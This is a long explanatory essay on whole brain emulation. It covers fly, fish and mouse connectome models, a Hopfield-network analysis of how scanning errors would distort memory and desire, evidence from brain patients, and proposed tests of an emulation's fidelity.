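Here *n* is the number of synapses in the connection and *s* is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits. The researchers inferred *s* from the transmitter that each neuron seemed to use. The constant *k* is the same for the whole brain, and Mineault says the researchers set it by trial and error. A connection with 20 synapses is therefore four times as strong as one with five.

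When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis to feed. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae also activated the neurons that trigger grooming. These results from such a crude model are evidence that wiring contains a good deal of information about behaviour.

However, it may be better evidence for flies than for people. Mineault notes that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their wiring drives much of what flies do, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain acts as an internal compass, and the connections between these neurons move activity around the ring as the fly turns. People have instincts and reflexes too, but they have to learn beliefs such as that a brother can't be trusted with money.

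Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 64 types of visual neuron, with tens of thousands of neurons in total, and took the connections from the fly's connectome. They found the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos of natural scenes, since a fly needs to detect motion to survive, rather than by fitting it to recordings of neurons.

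They then showed the trained network the stimuli that earlier experimenters had shown to living flies. The researchers stress on their website, Machine Learning for Science (2024), that nothing guaranteed a match between individual neurons in the model and in the animals. Yet the model predicted activity across the visual system quite well. The researchers also found that the method is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains, presumably because fewer connections leave fewer ways to do the same job.

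This method is hard to extend to a personality. A fly's visual system has to detect motion, but there is no comparable task for the part of a woman's brain that makes her loyal to an old friend. Training a model to perform a task well also pushes it towards what any good visual system would do. The recordings came from many different flies, so a match shows that the model resembles a typical fly's visual system, not that it is a good copy of a particular fly's.

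Researchers have since built on both models. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* quotes Sebastian Seung, a leader of the project that mapped the first complete fly brain, as saying that the two models began an entirely new field. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used simulated wiring to look for the neurons that produce the rhythm of walking. A central pattern generator is a circuit that can produce a rhythm without receiving a rhythmic input.

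The connectome of the male fly should help, because it includes the nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. In the preprint, they sorted its neurons into 11,691 types, averaging about 14 neurons each. Modellers could therefore measure a few neurons of each type and give the same values to the rest, which would greatly reduce the number of unknowns. But the model could then preserve differences between individuals only in the wiring.

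### The uploaded fly and the digital sphinx

The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 was the Shiu model attached to a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how the company had measured this. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained more carefully how the system works.

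The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates the touch neurons in the antennae. The simulation then calculates the brain's response and passes the activity of a few output neurons to the body, whose movement changes what the fly senses next. Most of what makes the fly look alive did not come from the connectome.

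| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons | The fly connectome |
| Strength of each connection | Synapse count from the connectome, multiplied by one constant |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Inferred from each neuron's likely transmitter |
| Behaviour of single neurons | One standard equation for all of them |
| Vision | The separate model by Lappalainen and colleagues, with little effect on what the fly does |
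| Effect of the brain's signals on the body | A few output neurons, chosen from earlier experiments, with effects set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

Eon Systems compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. If we know their positions, we can predict a lot about the car without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair for studying how a fly chooses between feeding and grooming. But a real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain and work in groups, and Eon used only a handful.

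The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the virtual world may have been so simple that only one action made sense at each moment. The fly grooms when dust builds up and eats when it touches food. A viewer can't tell whether the brain model determined the action or the set-up left no alternative.

Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues responded to Eon with an experiment that was also a parody. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected the nervous system of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly. They left the worm network fixed and trained additional artificial networks to translate between it and the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for getting closer to a goal. The goal here was to walk like a real fly, and the sphinx learned to walk.

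The Transmitter says that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join the system's parts, while Eon describes imitation-trained controllers and connections set by hand. On either account, much of the system's behavior depended on added parts. Srinivas Turaga, who helped create the fly visual model, said that a random network attached to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, partly agreed, saying it was fair to call the system less than a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

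The sphinx does not prove that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. Its eLife reviewers noted that Brunton's team had not tried a random or shuffled connectome in place of the worm's. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so their nervous system may have supplied a useful rhythm for the legs. One reviewer suspected that it would be harder to make the worm network navigate by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built it that way. At a minimum, modellers should show that their model outperforms the same system with scrambled wiring.

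The problem returned in September 2026, when hobbyists used the new male fly connectome to play video games and control a robot. Mineault looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator admitted that he had overtrained the fly on a single track and that it failed on others. Some projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or changed the strengths of its connections during training, so the original wiring hardly mattered.

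### Fish and mice

Fly modellers mostly have wiring without recordings from the same animal. Larval zebrafish are more promising for collecting both, because they are small and transparent. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging now covers nearly all of a larva's brain. Calcium signals are slower than the firing that causes them, so the recordings don't show every spike. No method has yet captured single spikes in more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers have also imaged several whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, and software has traced the neurons, though people are still correcting its mistakes.

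Such data make a standard test possible. Modellers receive a stretch of recorded activity, and in some versions the wiring diagram, and predict what the neurons will do next. They then compare their predictions with recordings they have not seen. Researchers can use these tests to check whether adding the wiring diagram improves the predictions, which is much better than judging a model by how lifelike it looks.

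Still, predicting the next few seconds is easier than emulating a fish. Calcium signals change slowly, so a model can do fairly well by predicting that little will change. The test also starts each prediction from real activity, while an emulation has to continue from its own output. If an error grew by 1% at each millisecond step, it would be about 21,000 times larger after one second (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Real networks dampen many errors, but a short prediction can't show whether the model does.

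Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want models to predict what happens when experimenters interfere with the brain. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested this with models trained on recordings from mice. They compared how well ordinary artificial networks and spiking networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons predicted the effect of switching neurons on or off with light. Some of the biological features improved the predictions, both in simulated data and in mice. So a model trained on recordings seems to benefit from knowledge of how brains are built, even without a complete map.

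The best mouse data come from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded the activity of neurons in about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue under an electron microscope. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the data have both recorded activity and a place in the wiring diagram. Artificial networks that start with this wiring have done better at decision-making tasks than networks that start without it. These networks use the mouse's wiring as a starting point for learning something else, so they are not copies of the mouse.

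A cubic millimetre is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Researchers have also mapped a piece of human cortex of about the same size, but a human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the piece is less than a millionth of the whole. Modellers can learn from it what human neurons and synapses look like, but not much about the person it came from.

### Lo-fi emulation

Mapping the rest would be expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstruction cost $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and costs about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's. At a 2023 workshop near Oxford, Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome said he thought technicians could scan every synapse in a human brain within a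 year for less than $100 million, according to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). His estimate doesn't include tracing every neuron after the scan, so the two figures don't directly conflict.

Builders of a lo-fi emulation would fit a simplified brain model to recordings of one individual's activity and behaviour, instead of making a complete scan. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, brought researchers together at a 2023 workshop partly because many of them expected advanced AI to arrive soon. They wanted to know whether some form of emulation could be ready in time to provide software with human values. One group there worked on a project called "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads".

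*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists a group of talks on lo-fi approaches at the following year's meeting in Berkeley and a proposed prize for a lo-fi mouse brain. The neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut was working on a "Turing Test" for clones of animals that would use precise models of their behaviour. Mineault spoke about a possible route to whole brain emulation from neuroscience foundation models, which are large models trained on recordings from many brains. Researchers could adapt such a model to one individual with a smaller amount of new data.

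Recordings contain less information about an individual than one might hope. Suppose implants recorded a million neurons, each firing about once a second, and registered every spike to the nearest millisecond. Information theory gives a maximum of about 11.4 bits per neuron per second, or 1.4 million bytes per second for all of them. Collecting the 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes that hold one strength for every synapse in a human brain would take

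6 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 4 × 10⁸ seconds,

or roughly 13 years of continuous recording. It would really take much longer, because neurons tend to fire together and so provide less new information. A lo-fi emulation does not try to recover every synapse, of course. But it has to fill in whatever the recordings leave out, and the filling would come from other people.

Even a large set of recordings can miss a memory that the animal had no occasion to use. Imagine a mouse that presses the left lever for food fifty times a day and once received a shock in a red box. If researchers record it for a month in a cage with a lever and no red box, a model could learn the lever habit very well. It might also learn how quickly the mouse gives up when no food comes and how boldly it explores. But the recordings might not reveal the memory of the shock, so the model would probably walk straight into the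 red box.

A lo-fi copy of a person would have similar gaps. It might keep frequent habits, common preferences and much of the person's temperament, since these affect behaviour every day. It would probably lose memories and beliefs that never came up, such as the name of a primary school teacher or a promise made to a dying parent. A copy made from a scan could hold memories the person hadn't thought about for years, but the scan would be a poor guide to how strongly they wanted things. Combining a scan with recordings of the same person therefore looks better than using either alone, if there is enough money to do both.

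### One particular animal

No published animal model has been shown to keep the learned habits of the individual it came from. The fly models can feed and groom, but so can nearly any fly. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories, because its connections never change. Those fixed connections could still carry something the fly learned before it died, but nobody can check, because there is no record of what it had learned. The formula in the Shiu model would also leave out any learning that changed the strength of some synapses without changing their number.

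One group at the 2023 Foresight workshop proposed to start with this problem: find the simplest set of neurons that could hold a memory, upload those neurons and verify that the memory was still there. The participants voted the proposal into second place, which came with a $2,000 grant.

In a simple version of the experiment, researchers could train one fly to approach a smell and another to avoid it, then scan both brains. Modellers who did not know which fly was which would build an emulation of each and test its response to the smell. They would have a 1 in 2 chance of getting one pair right by luck, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten pairs out of ten. The researchers would need to balance the training so that nothing else distinguished the two groups, and use flies whose preferences had not differed beforehand. A positive result would cover only one learned preference in a fly, but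 it would be the first evidence that an emulation had kept something an individual had learned.

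## How a crude emulation would go wrong

If one of those emulated flies headed for the wrong smell, the modellers might have estimated every synapse a little wrongly, some too strong and some too weak. The tracing software might have missed some connections, or the modellers might have made one mistake that affected the whole brain, such as setting every neuron's firing threshold too high. A crude emulation of a person would probably contain all three kinds of error, but they would do different damage.

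Random errors are likely because a synapse's size is only a rough guide to its strength. The map can also leave out synapses. Linssen and Koene note that people who checked the reconstructed brain of a fruit fly larva by hand found signs of this. Shared errors can come from any number applied everywhere, such as the constant that multiplies every synapse count in the Shiu fly model, or from a typical neuromodulator value that doesn't suit the person.

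### Fifty memories in a thousand units

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, is a simple model of memory in which one can calculate the effect of each error. A network might have 1,000 units, each either on (+1) or off (−1). A memory is a pattern of which units are on and which are off. Each pair of units has a connection whose weight pushes the two towards the same state if it is positive and towards opposite states if it is negative.

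The weights store the patterns. Each of 50 random patterns adds 1/1,000 to the weight between two units if they are in the same state in that pattern, and subtracts 1/1,000 if they are not. To recall a memory, each unit multiplies the state of every other unit by the weight between them and adds up the results. It switches on if the total is above a threshold, here zero, and off if it is below. A network that starts with a slightly damaged pattern will usually repair it, much as a smell can bring back a whole memory.

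Suppose the network is already in one of its stored patterns. That pattern adds a signal of 1 to each unit's sum, in the right direction. The other 49 patterns add noise, made up of about 49,000 amounts of plus or minus 1/1,000, which mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.22. A unit switches to the wrong state only if the noise outweighs the signal, and the chance of this in one update is about 0.0004%.

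One formula covers all three kinds of error:

error = Φ(−(*c* − *θ*) / √(*c*(*P*/*N* + *N*ε²)))

*N* is the number of units, *P* the number of patterns, *c* the fraction of connections that remain, ε the typical random error in each weight, and *θ* the rise in the threshold. Φ(−*z*) is the chance that a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution falls more than *z* standard deviations below its average. The formula is for units that should be on, and *c* − *θ* becomes *c* + *θ* for units that should be off.

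| Change to the network | Signal minus threshold | Noise | Units that go wrong in one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.22 | 0.0004% |
| Random error in each weight, twice the weights' own spread | 1 | 0.50 | 2.3% |
| Half the connections deleted at random | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08% |
| 80% of the connections deleted at random | 0.2 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| Threshold raised by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.3% of active units |
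| Threshold raised by 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 19% of active units |

The network tolerates random errors well. The weights have a spread of √*P*/*N*, or about 0.007. When the errors are twice that large, about a third of the weights have the wrong sign, but nearly 98% of the units still end up in the right state because each unit adds up so many weights that most of the errors cancel.

Deleting connections does little harm if the deletions are spread evenly. With half the connections gone, fewer than one unit in 1,000 ends up in the wrong state. But if the same number of deletions removed all the input to half the units, those 500 units would be in the right state only by chance, and about 250 would be wrong. Tracing errors in a real scan might well be concentrated in this way, because one break in a neuron's branch removes every synapse beyond it.

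A higher threshold doesn't necessarily cause more mistakes than random errors do. A rise of 0.5 affects only 1.3% of the active units and almost none of the others. But the mistakes all switch off units that should be on, and this happens in all 50 patterns. If 500 units should be on, a rise of 0.8 switches off about 93 of them. No weight has changed, so the memories are all still there, and lowering the threshold would restore them.

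Deleted connections are harder to compensate for. If 80% were lost, multiplying the surviving weights by five would bring the signal back to 1, but the noise would also rise fivefold, to 0.5, so the error would stay at 2.3%.

These figures are for a single update. To stay stable over many updates, a memory needs a lower error rate, because each wrong unit sends wrong signals to the others. In the 1980s physicists calculated that a large Hopfield network loses all its memories when it stores more than about 138 patterns per 1,000 units. At that limit the error in a single update is still under 0.4%, so a network with an error of 2.3% could easily lose the pattern.

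In a brain, unlike in a Hopfield network, each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, signals usually cross a synapse in one direction, and chemicals alter how the cells respond. A real person's memories also resemble each other far more than random patterns do. So the percentages are not estimates of how many synapses an emulation could lose without harm. But the calculation shows that a network can lose a lot of detail and keep its memories, and that it can also recall badly when every weight is correct.

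### Which mental properties would suffer

Nobody has built an emulation that could show how these errors would affect a person, so the following is inference.

Random errors would probably do the most harm to memories that depend on small differences. An emulated woman might confuse two cousins, misremember a door code or think that something happened on a different holiday. Her temperament should suffer less. Beliefs connected to many parts of her life, such as her belief that she has a sister, should survive better than isolated facts. This assumes that real memories are spread over many synapses. If some depend on only a few synapses, random errors could wipe them out.

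Missing connections could cause wider gaps. Linssen and Koene warn that they might erase or distort existing memories, which would look like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. The effects would depend largely on which connections were missing. If the connections between a man's memories of his father and the circuits for fear and affection were missing, he might remember his father in detail but feel nothing about him.

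The division between missing connections and shared errors is also less clear in a scan than in the toy network. Many fibres that carry dopamine and serotonin are long and thin, so software might be more likely to lose them. Scattered tracing mistakes could then lower the supply of a neuromodulator across much of the brain.

Shared errors seem the most likely to produce what Bostrom calls a distorted emulation, which knows what the person knew but differs in mood, energy and the strength of its desires. Its beliefs might change later, because someone who has become more anxious tends to notice more dangers and may come to believe that the neighbourhood is unsafe, although nothing in it has changed.

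Large errors that affected the whole emulation would be easy to spot. If excitation were much too strong everywhere, the emulation would have something like a seizure, and if it were much too weak, the emulation might never wake up. Modellers would see this and adjust the model until it could hold a conversation. The remaining errors would mostly be ones that didn't stop it from talking, such as a change of temperament.

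Hanson (1994) was less hopeful in *If Uploads Come First*. He expected most models that were almost good enough but failed on important details, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, to go mad or attempt suicide. That may be right for a bad enough failure, but human hormone levels vary a good deal without driving people mad, so a range of errors should change someone without destroying them.

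### Evidence from patients

Illness and injury sometimes destroy one of the properties that an emulation might lose and spare others. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. For his remaining 55 years, Molaison could form hardly any new memories of facts or events. At each visit he failed to recognise researchers who had known him for decades, yet they found him consistently polite and good-humoured. But he seemed unusually indifferent to hunger and pain, perhaps because the surgeon had also removed most of his amygdala.

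Molaison's case is decent evidence that a recognisable character can survive without the ability to form new memories. It is weaker evidence that character would survive a bad scan, because Molaison kept many memories from his early life. An emulation with missing connections might learn well but have lost its childhood memories.

Frontotemporal dementia has nearly the opposite effect. In the survey by Strohminger and Nichols, its sufferers were the ones who seemed most changed to their relatives. Its behavioural form changes people's conduct while their memory remains fairly good, at least at first. But it does this by killing neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes, which is closer to missing connections than to a shared error. So connections missing from the wrong place can change a person's conduct while sparing their memories.

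The closest parallel to a shared error is a side effect of treatment for Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. These drugs also act outside the circuits for movement. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) reports that stimulating receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which are important for reward, has been associated with compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sexual behaviour.

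Daniel Weintraub and colleagues looked for these disorders in 3,090 patients. In early results that MDedge reported from a conference, 17% of patients on dopamine agonists had at least one, compared with 7% of the other patients. Compulsive buying affected 7.2% of patients on agonists and 2.9% of the others, and pathological gambling affected 3.5% and 1.6%.

Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but other evidence suggests that the drugs are a cause. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%, and neither sex nor other medicines explained it. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, found that the risk rose with the dose.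 *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, reports that lowering the dose usually helps. Similarly, lowering the threshold restores the memories in the Hopfield network.

Estimates of how common the problem is depend on the patients studied and the questions asked. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* reports rates of 26.5% to 29.3% from a two-year study. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, about 45% of patients had at least one impulse control behaviour, but the list included an excessive interest in hobbies. U.S. Pharmacist has raised the possibility that the disease itself also contributes. In the Spanish study, 12.7% of patients had an impulse control disorder, compared with 1.6% of people without Parkinson's.

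A patient who gambles away his savings while taking one of these drugs may still remember his childhood, know what he earns and understand the odds. The drug has changed how strongly he wants to bet. If an emulation's reward system were too sensitive, it might also have accurate beliefs but altered desires.

But 83% of the patients on agonists in Weintraub's survey had none of these disorders, so a chemical shift doesn't affect everyone equally. The Spanish patients who developed compulsions were more likely to have been impulsive before the illness. The same error might therefore ruin one emulated person and leave another much as before, and modellers who tested their method on a placid volunteer could be too confident about the next person.

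None of these patients is a close match for an emulation. Their brains can adjust to damage in ways that an emulation might not. A dopamine agonist disturbs mainly one chemical system, whereas a crude emulation could have small errors in dozens of systems. Injury and dementia also leave the patient with a body and healthy tissue elsewhere in the brain. The cases are good evidence that some of a person's memory, conduct and desires can change while the rest stay the same, and that a shift in brain chemistry can cause this. They give little idea of how large an error an emulation could tolerate, and they can't show what a person would be like with an error that no human brain has had.

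### Errors that grow as the emulation learns

An emulation might seem right on its first day and be wrong a year later. Timothy Lee, quoted on Overcoming Bias, predicted that tiny inaccuracies in the model neurons would grow into large errors, as they do in a weather forecast. He is surely right about the exact sequence of an emulation's thoughts, but a person's habits and tastes may be more like the climate, which is much more predictable than the weather.

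The climate does change if something pushes it steadily in one direction, and a faulty learning rule could do this to an emulation. Let *d* be the error in a neuron's average synaptic strength. Suppose the faulty rule adds an amount *b* each day, while mechanisms that stabilise the neuron remove a fraction *r* of the existing error:

*d*(tomorrow) = (1 − *r*) × *d*(today) + *b*

If *b* is 0.1% a day and the emulation has no stabilising mechanisms, the error reaches 36.5% after a year. If the mechanisms remove 1% of the error a day (*r*), it levels off at *b*/*r*, or 10%. The computing power saved by leaving them out would therefore not be worth the larger error.

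The self-correcting mechanisms would also have to hold the neuron at the right level. If the modellers set that level 10% too high, the mechanisms would gradually strengthen even perfectly scanned synapses until they were 10% too strong. Working self-correction could therefore make an initially good copy worse.

The emulation's own behaviour would add to the problem. The copy that remembers loving the piano but has no desire to play would stop practising and stop seeing the friends it used to play with, and after a few years it would play badly. The scan captured its skill and friendships correctly, but it would lose both because of an error in one desire. Similarly, a slightly more anxious copy might avoid the parties where it would have learned that most strangers are harmless.

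The patients on dopamine drugs may illustrate slow damage of this kind. Binck and colleagues followed 156 patients for two years and found that compulsions became more common among those taking agonists. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, cites a French study in which 46% of patients on agonists developed an impulse control disorder within five years. Some of this may just reflect the longer period or dose changes, but it fits the idea that a constant shift in brain chemistry can take years to change what a person does.

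An emulation could go through those years very quickly. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* discusses emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed, which would live through a year in less than nine hours. Hanson also thought that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or lose the ability to learn. No human has lived that long, so nobody knows whether this would happen.

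A faithful copy would also change, but for the same reasons the person would, such as a bereavement or a new job, rather than because of an incorrect parameter in the model.

### The wrong body

A simulated body could introduce errors of its own. If it always signaled a slightly fast heartbeat or slightly high cortisol, even a perfectly copied brain might feel tense all day. This shared error would come from outside the brain, so searching the scan would not reveal it. The emulation would also learn from the tension, and might come to think of its work or its visitors as stressful.

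Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, expects much worse. He concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, because human minds are adapted to the Stone Age. He argues that depression and other mental illnesses show how badly even modern life suits them, and that disembodied existence would be a far bigger change. Modellers could simulate sunlight, exercise and a suitable diet, but for every factor they controlled there might be thousands they had never considered.

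The point about unknown factors is good, but "almost certainly" is too strong. By Dourado's own figures, 85% of people in developed countries are not severely depressed, though they live nothing like hunter-gatherers. People whose injuries leave them unable to move or feel most of their body often suffer terribly, but most do not go insane. An emulation would not have to be disembodied either. Hanson accepts that one with no link to the world would probably go mad, but he thinks very crude eyes or ears and fingers might be enough for a life worth living and for work such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

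Even if an emulation with crude senses stayed sane, it might lose interest in food, sex or walking in the hills because its virtual versions of them were so poor. It could be hard to tell whether the brain model had lost the desire or the simulated body had given it nothing to enjoy.

### Why early errors might not last

Brains tolerate injury, drugs and noise. Hanson argued in 1994 that since small disturbances don't upset the brain's state, some good-enough model of its parts should exist, though it might be hard to find. The Hopfield network shows how such tolerance can arise without anyone designing it.

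Feng and Du (2026), in *Brain Learning Principles Utilizing Non-Ideal Factors in Neural Circuits*, argue that the brain computes so well because of its noise, irregular structure and systematic errors. If this theoretical claim is right, a model that gave every neuron the same average values might work worse than the brain, even if those averages were correct. The claim would not make every error harmless, because a brain has learned to work with its own irregularities, and a bad scan would replace some of them with different ones.

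Modellers could also correct mistakes once the emulation was running. They could save its state, change one setting, observe the result and go back if it was worse. jefftk points out in *The Impact of Running People on Computers* that researchers could run randomised trials in which the treatment group and the control group were the same person. Doctors can't do this, because they can never see how a patient on a new drug would have felt that same week without it.

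Shared errors would be the easiest to correct by tuning, because modellers would have the fewest numbers to adjust, perhaps a few hundred neuromodulator levels instead of a strength for every synapse. Adjusting 200 neuromodulators one at a time, with three levels of each, would take 600 trials. But if the neuromodulators interact strongly, the right level of one depends on the levels of the others, and there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, combinations. Modellers would then have to rely on theory and on gradual improvement, which might stop at a setting that was only fairly good.

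The trials would harm the emulated people. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects that most experimental changes to an emulation would leave it cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and that experimenters would need to delete the failures to free computing power for the next attempts. Dourado doubts that society would allow many such attempts once the first emulation had gone mad.

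### Who would do the tuning

Tuning also needs a target, and if engineers choose the obvious one, mental health, they may mistake one of the person's traits for an error and remove it. Suppose a man had been gloomy all his life, and his emulation scores as depressed on a test. The engineers conclude that they set serotonin too low and raise it until the score is normal. The emulation still knows all his stories, but it is now cheerful and seems like a stranger to his widow.

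They could ask the emulation what it wanted, but its answer would reflect its current desires. The copy with no wish to play the piano might see no reason to restore it. Relatives could describe what the person had been like, but they would remember some sides of him better than others, and many different settings might satisfy them equally well.

Employers would have a simpler target, since they would be satisfied with the altered but productive workers Hanson has in mind. In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he predicts that most emulations will descend from the few hundred people who prove most productive. A good but altered copy could therefore be duplicated millions of times, along with its errors.

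Hanson doesn't expect the alterations to go very far. He told Horgan that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, even desires that no longer served a purpose. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, beyond "a limited set of tweaks". But a dopamine agonist is a limited tweak too, and it can make a patient want to gamble even if the doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how the brain organises that desire. Engineers who understood the brain too poorly to design a new personality could still change the one they had copied, and keep the altered version if it worked harder.

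Anna Salamon, who developed her argument with Carl Shulman, warns in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulated brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Shulman thinks competition could cause this even if nobody wanted it. If a risky change to an emulation's values made it more productive, firms that refused the change might lose their business to firms that accepted it. Regulation could prevent this within one country, but he expects less regulated countries to gain an advantage.

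The economist Bryan Caplan argues in a post on Econlib (2016) that owners would want docile emulations, because docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones, and that emulation would be a quicker way to get them than genetic engineering. One of his readers objected that slaves are less productive than free workers. That may be true of people who resent their work, but an emulation tuned to be docile might not resent it. Profit could still limit how docile owners made their emulations, since removing all of a good engineer's stubbornness might also remove the engineer's willingness to insist that a bridge is unsafe.

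Tuning could also prevent drift. Shulman describes copies that work briefly and are then replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, so their values never have time to change. Salamon remarks that Big Brother could use this to keep people's goals fixed. The method would preserve any errors in the saved state. It would also prevent the ordinary changes of a human life, so an emulation that was faithful on its first day could, unlike any person, stay exactly the same for a century.

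## Testing whether the person survived

A destructive scan leaves no original to compare with the emulation, so testers would have to collect evidence while the person was still alive. Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests that the person and the emulation would each take, covering brain activity, skills, behaviour and memory. They would measure fidelity by how closely the two sets of results match, not by how well the emulation does. If the person was dyslexic, an emulation that reads fluently would be a worse copy than one with the same difficulty reading.

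Nobody has settled which tests to use or what would count as a pass. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on wiring diagrams of the brain, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. It seems sensible to test brain activity first, since that needs only short runs, and to leave the tests that keep an emulation awake for months until last.

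The tests of behaviour also need a control. Testers could give a language model everything the person wrote or said on record, but nothing from the scan, and ask it to answer as that person. If the language model passes a test, then an emulation passing the same test is no evidence that anything survived the scan.

### Recorded activity

A neuron doesn't respond identically each time it gets the same input, so even a perfect emulation can't match a recording exactly. Testers could show the person a short film many times and measure how much the neurons' responses vary between showings. If the emulation is accurate, its responses should differ from the person's by about as much as the person's own responses differ from one showing to the next.

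The obvious score, the correlation between a model's responses and the person's, would favour the wrong model. Suppose the film accounts for a quarter of the variance in a neuron's response, and the rest is noise. Two of the person's own responses then have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, and a perfect emulation's response has the same correlation with the person's. A model that left out the noise and always produced the neuron's average response, which no real neuron does, would have a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, twice the perfect emulation's score.

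Testers should therefore compare the variation as well as the average. Linssen and Koene list suitable measures, including how often neurons fire, the gaps between their spikes and how closely they fire together. These can expose errors in how the computer runs the model. For example, if it updates the neurons in time steps that are too long, they can fire in unison when real neurons wouldn't. Testers can shorten the steps and see whether the neurons stop doing this.

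These comparisons should also show if a threshold is too high across the whole brain. But they would miss errors in neurons that nobody recorded, and in memories or moods that the film didn't evoke. The test needs recordings that the modellers didn't use to build the emulation, since it might simply reproduce the ones they used. Nobody can yet interpret most neural activity, so testers who found a mismatch might not know whether it affected the person's love of music or their sense of balance.

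### Responses to a disturbance

Circuits with different synapses and ion channels can behave alike until their chemistry changes. Testers would therefore disturb the brain before the scan, disturb the emulation in the same way afterwards, and compare the responses. In animals, they could switch neurons on and off with light. A human volunteer might accept a magnetic pulse to the head, a night without sleep or a moderate dose of a well-understood drug.

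Suppose a sedative slows a man's reactions by 20% but a simulated dose slows his emulation's by 60%. The modellers may have given the emulation's neurons too many of the receptors the sedative acts on. But they may also have modelled the sedative badly, so it would be safer to test the emulation with several disturbances that work in different ways.

This kind of test can't find errors in a chemical system unless one of the disturbances affects it. It would also miss slow effects. A dopamine drug can take years to make a patient gamble, so testers who watched for only an afternoon would see nothing wrong.

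The control for tests of brain activity can be a lo-fi emulation trained on the same person's recordings, but not a language model, which has no neurons to record or sedate. The emulation might do very well on the film test and badly on the sedative test, because none of its training recordings were made under sedation.

### Memories nobody wrote down

To check a private memory, testers need to know the right answer without letting the emulation's builders see it. The person could learn eight words chosen at random from a list of 2,048 and practise them for several weeks. The person would type the phrase once into a device that keeps only a hash, a scrambled version that testers can use to confirm a correct answer but that is practically impossible to turn back into the words. There are 2,048⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible phrases, so if the emulation produces the right one and nobody has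 cheated, the phrase must have come from the brain.

A phrase that someone has rehearsed for weeks may survive a bad scan better than most memories do, so testers would also want to ask about ordinary events, which they could learn about from people who were there.

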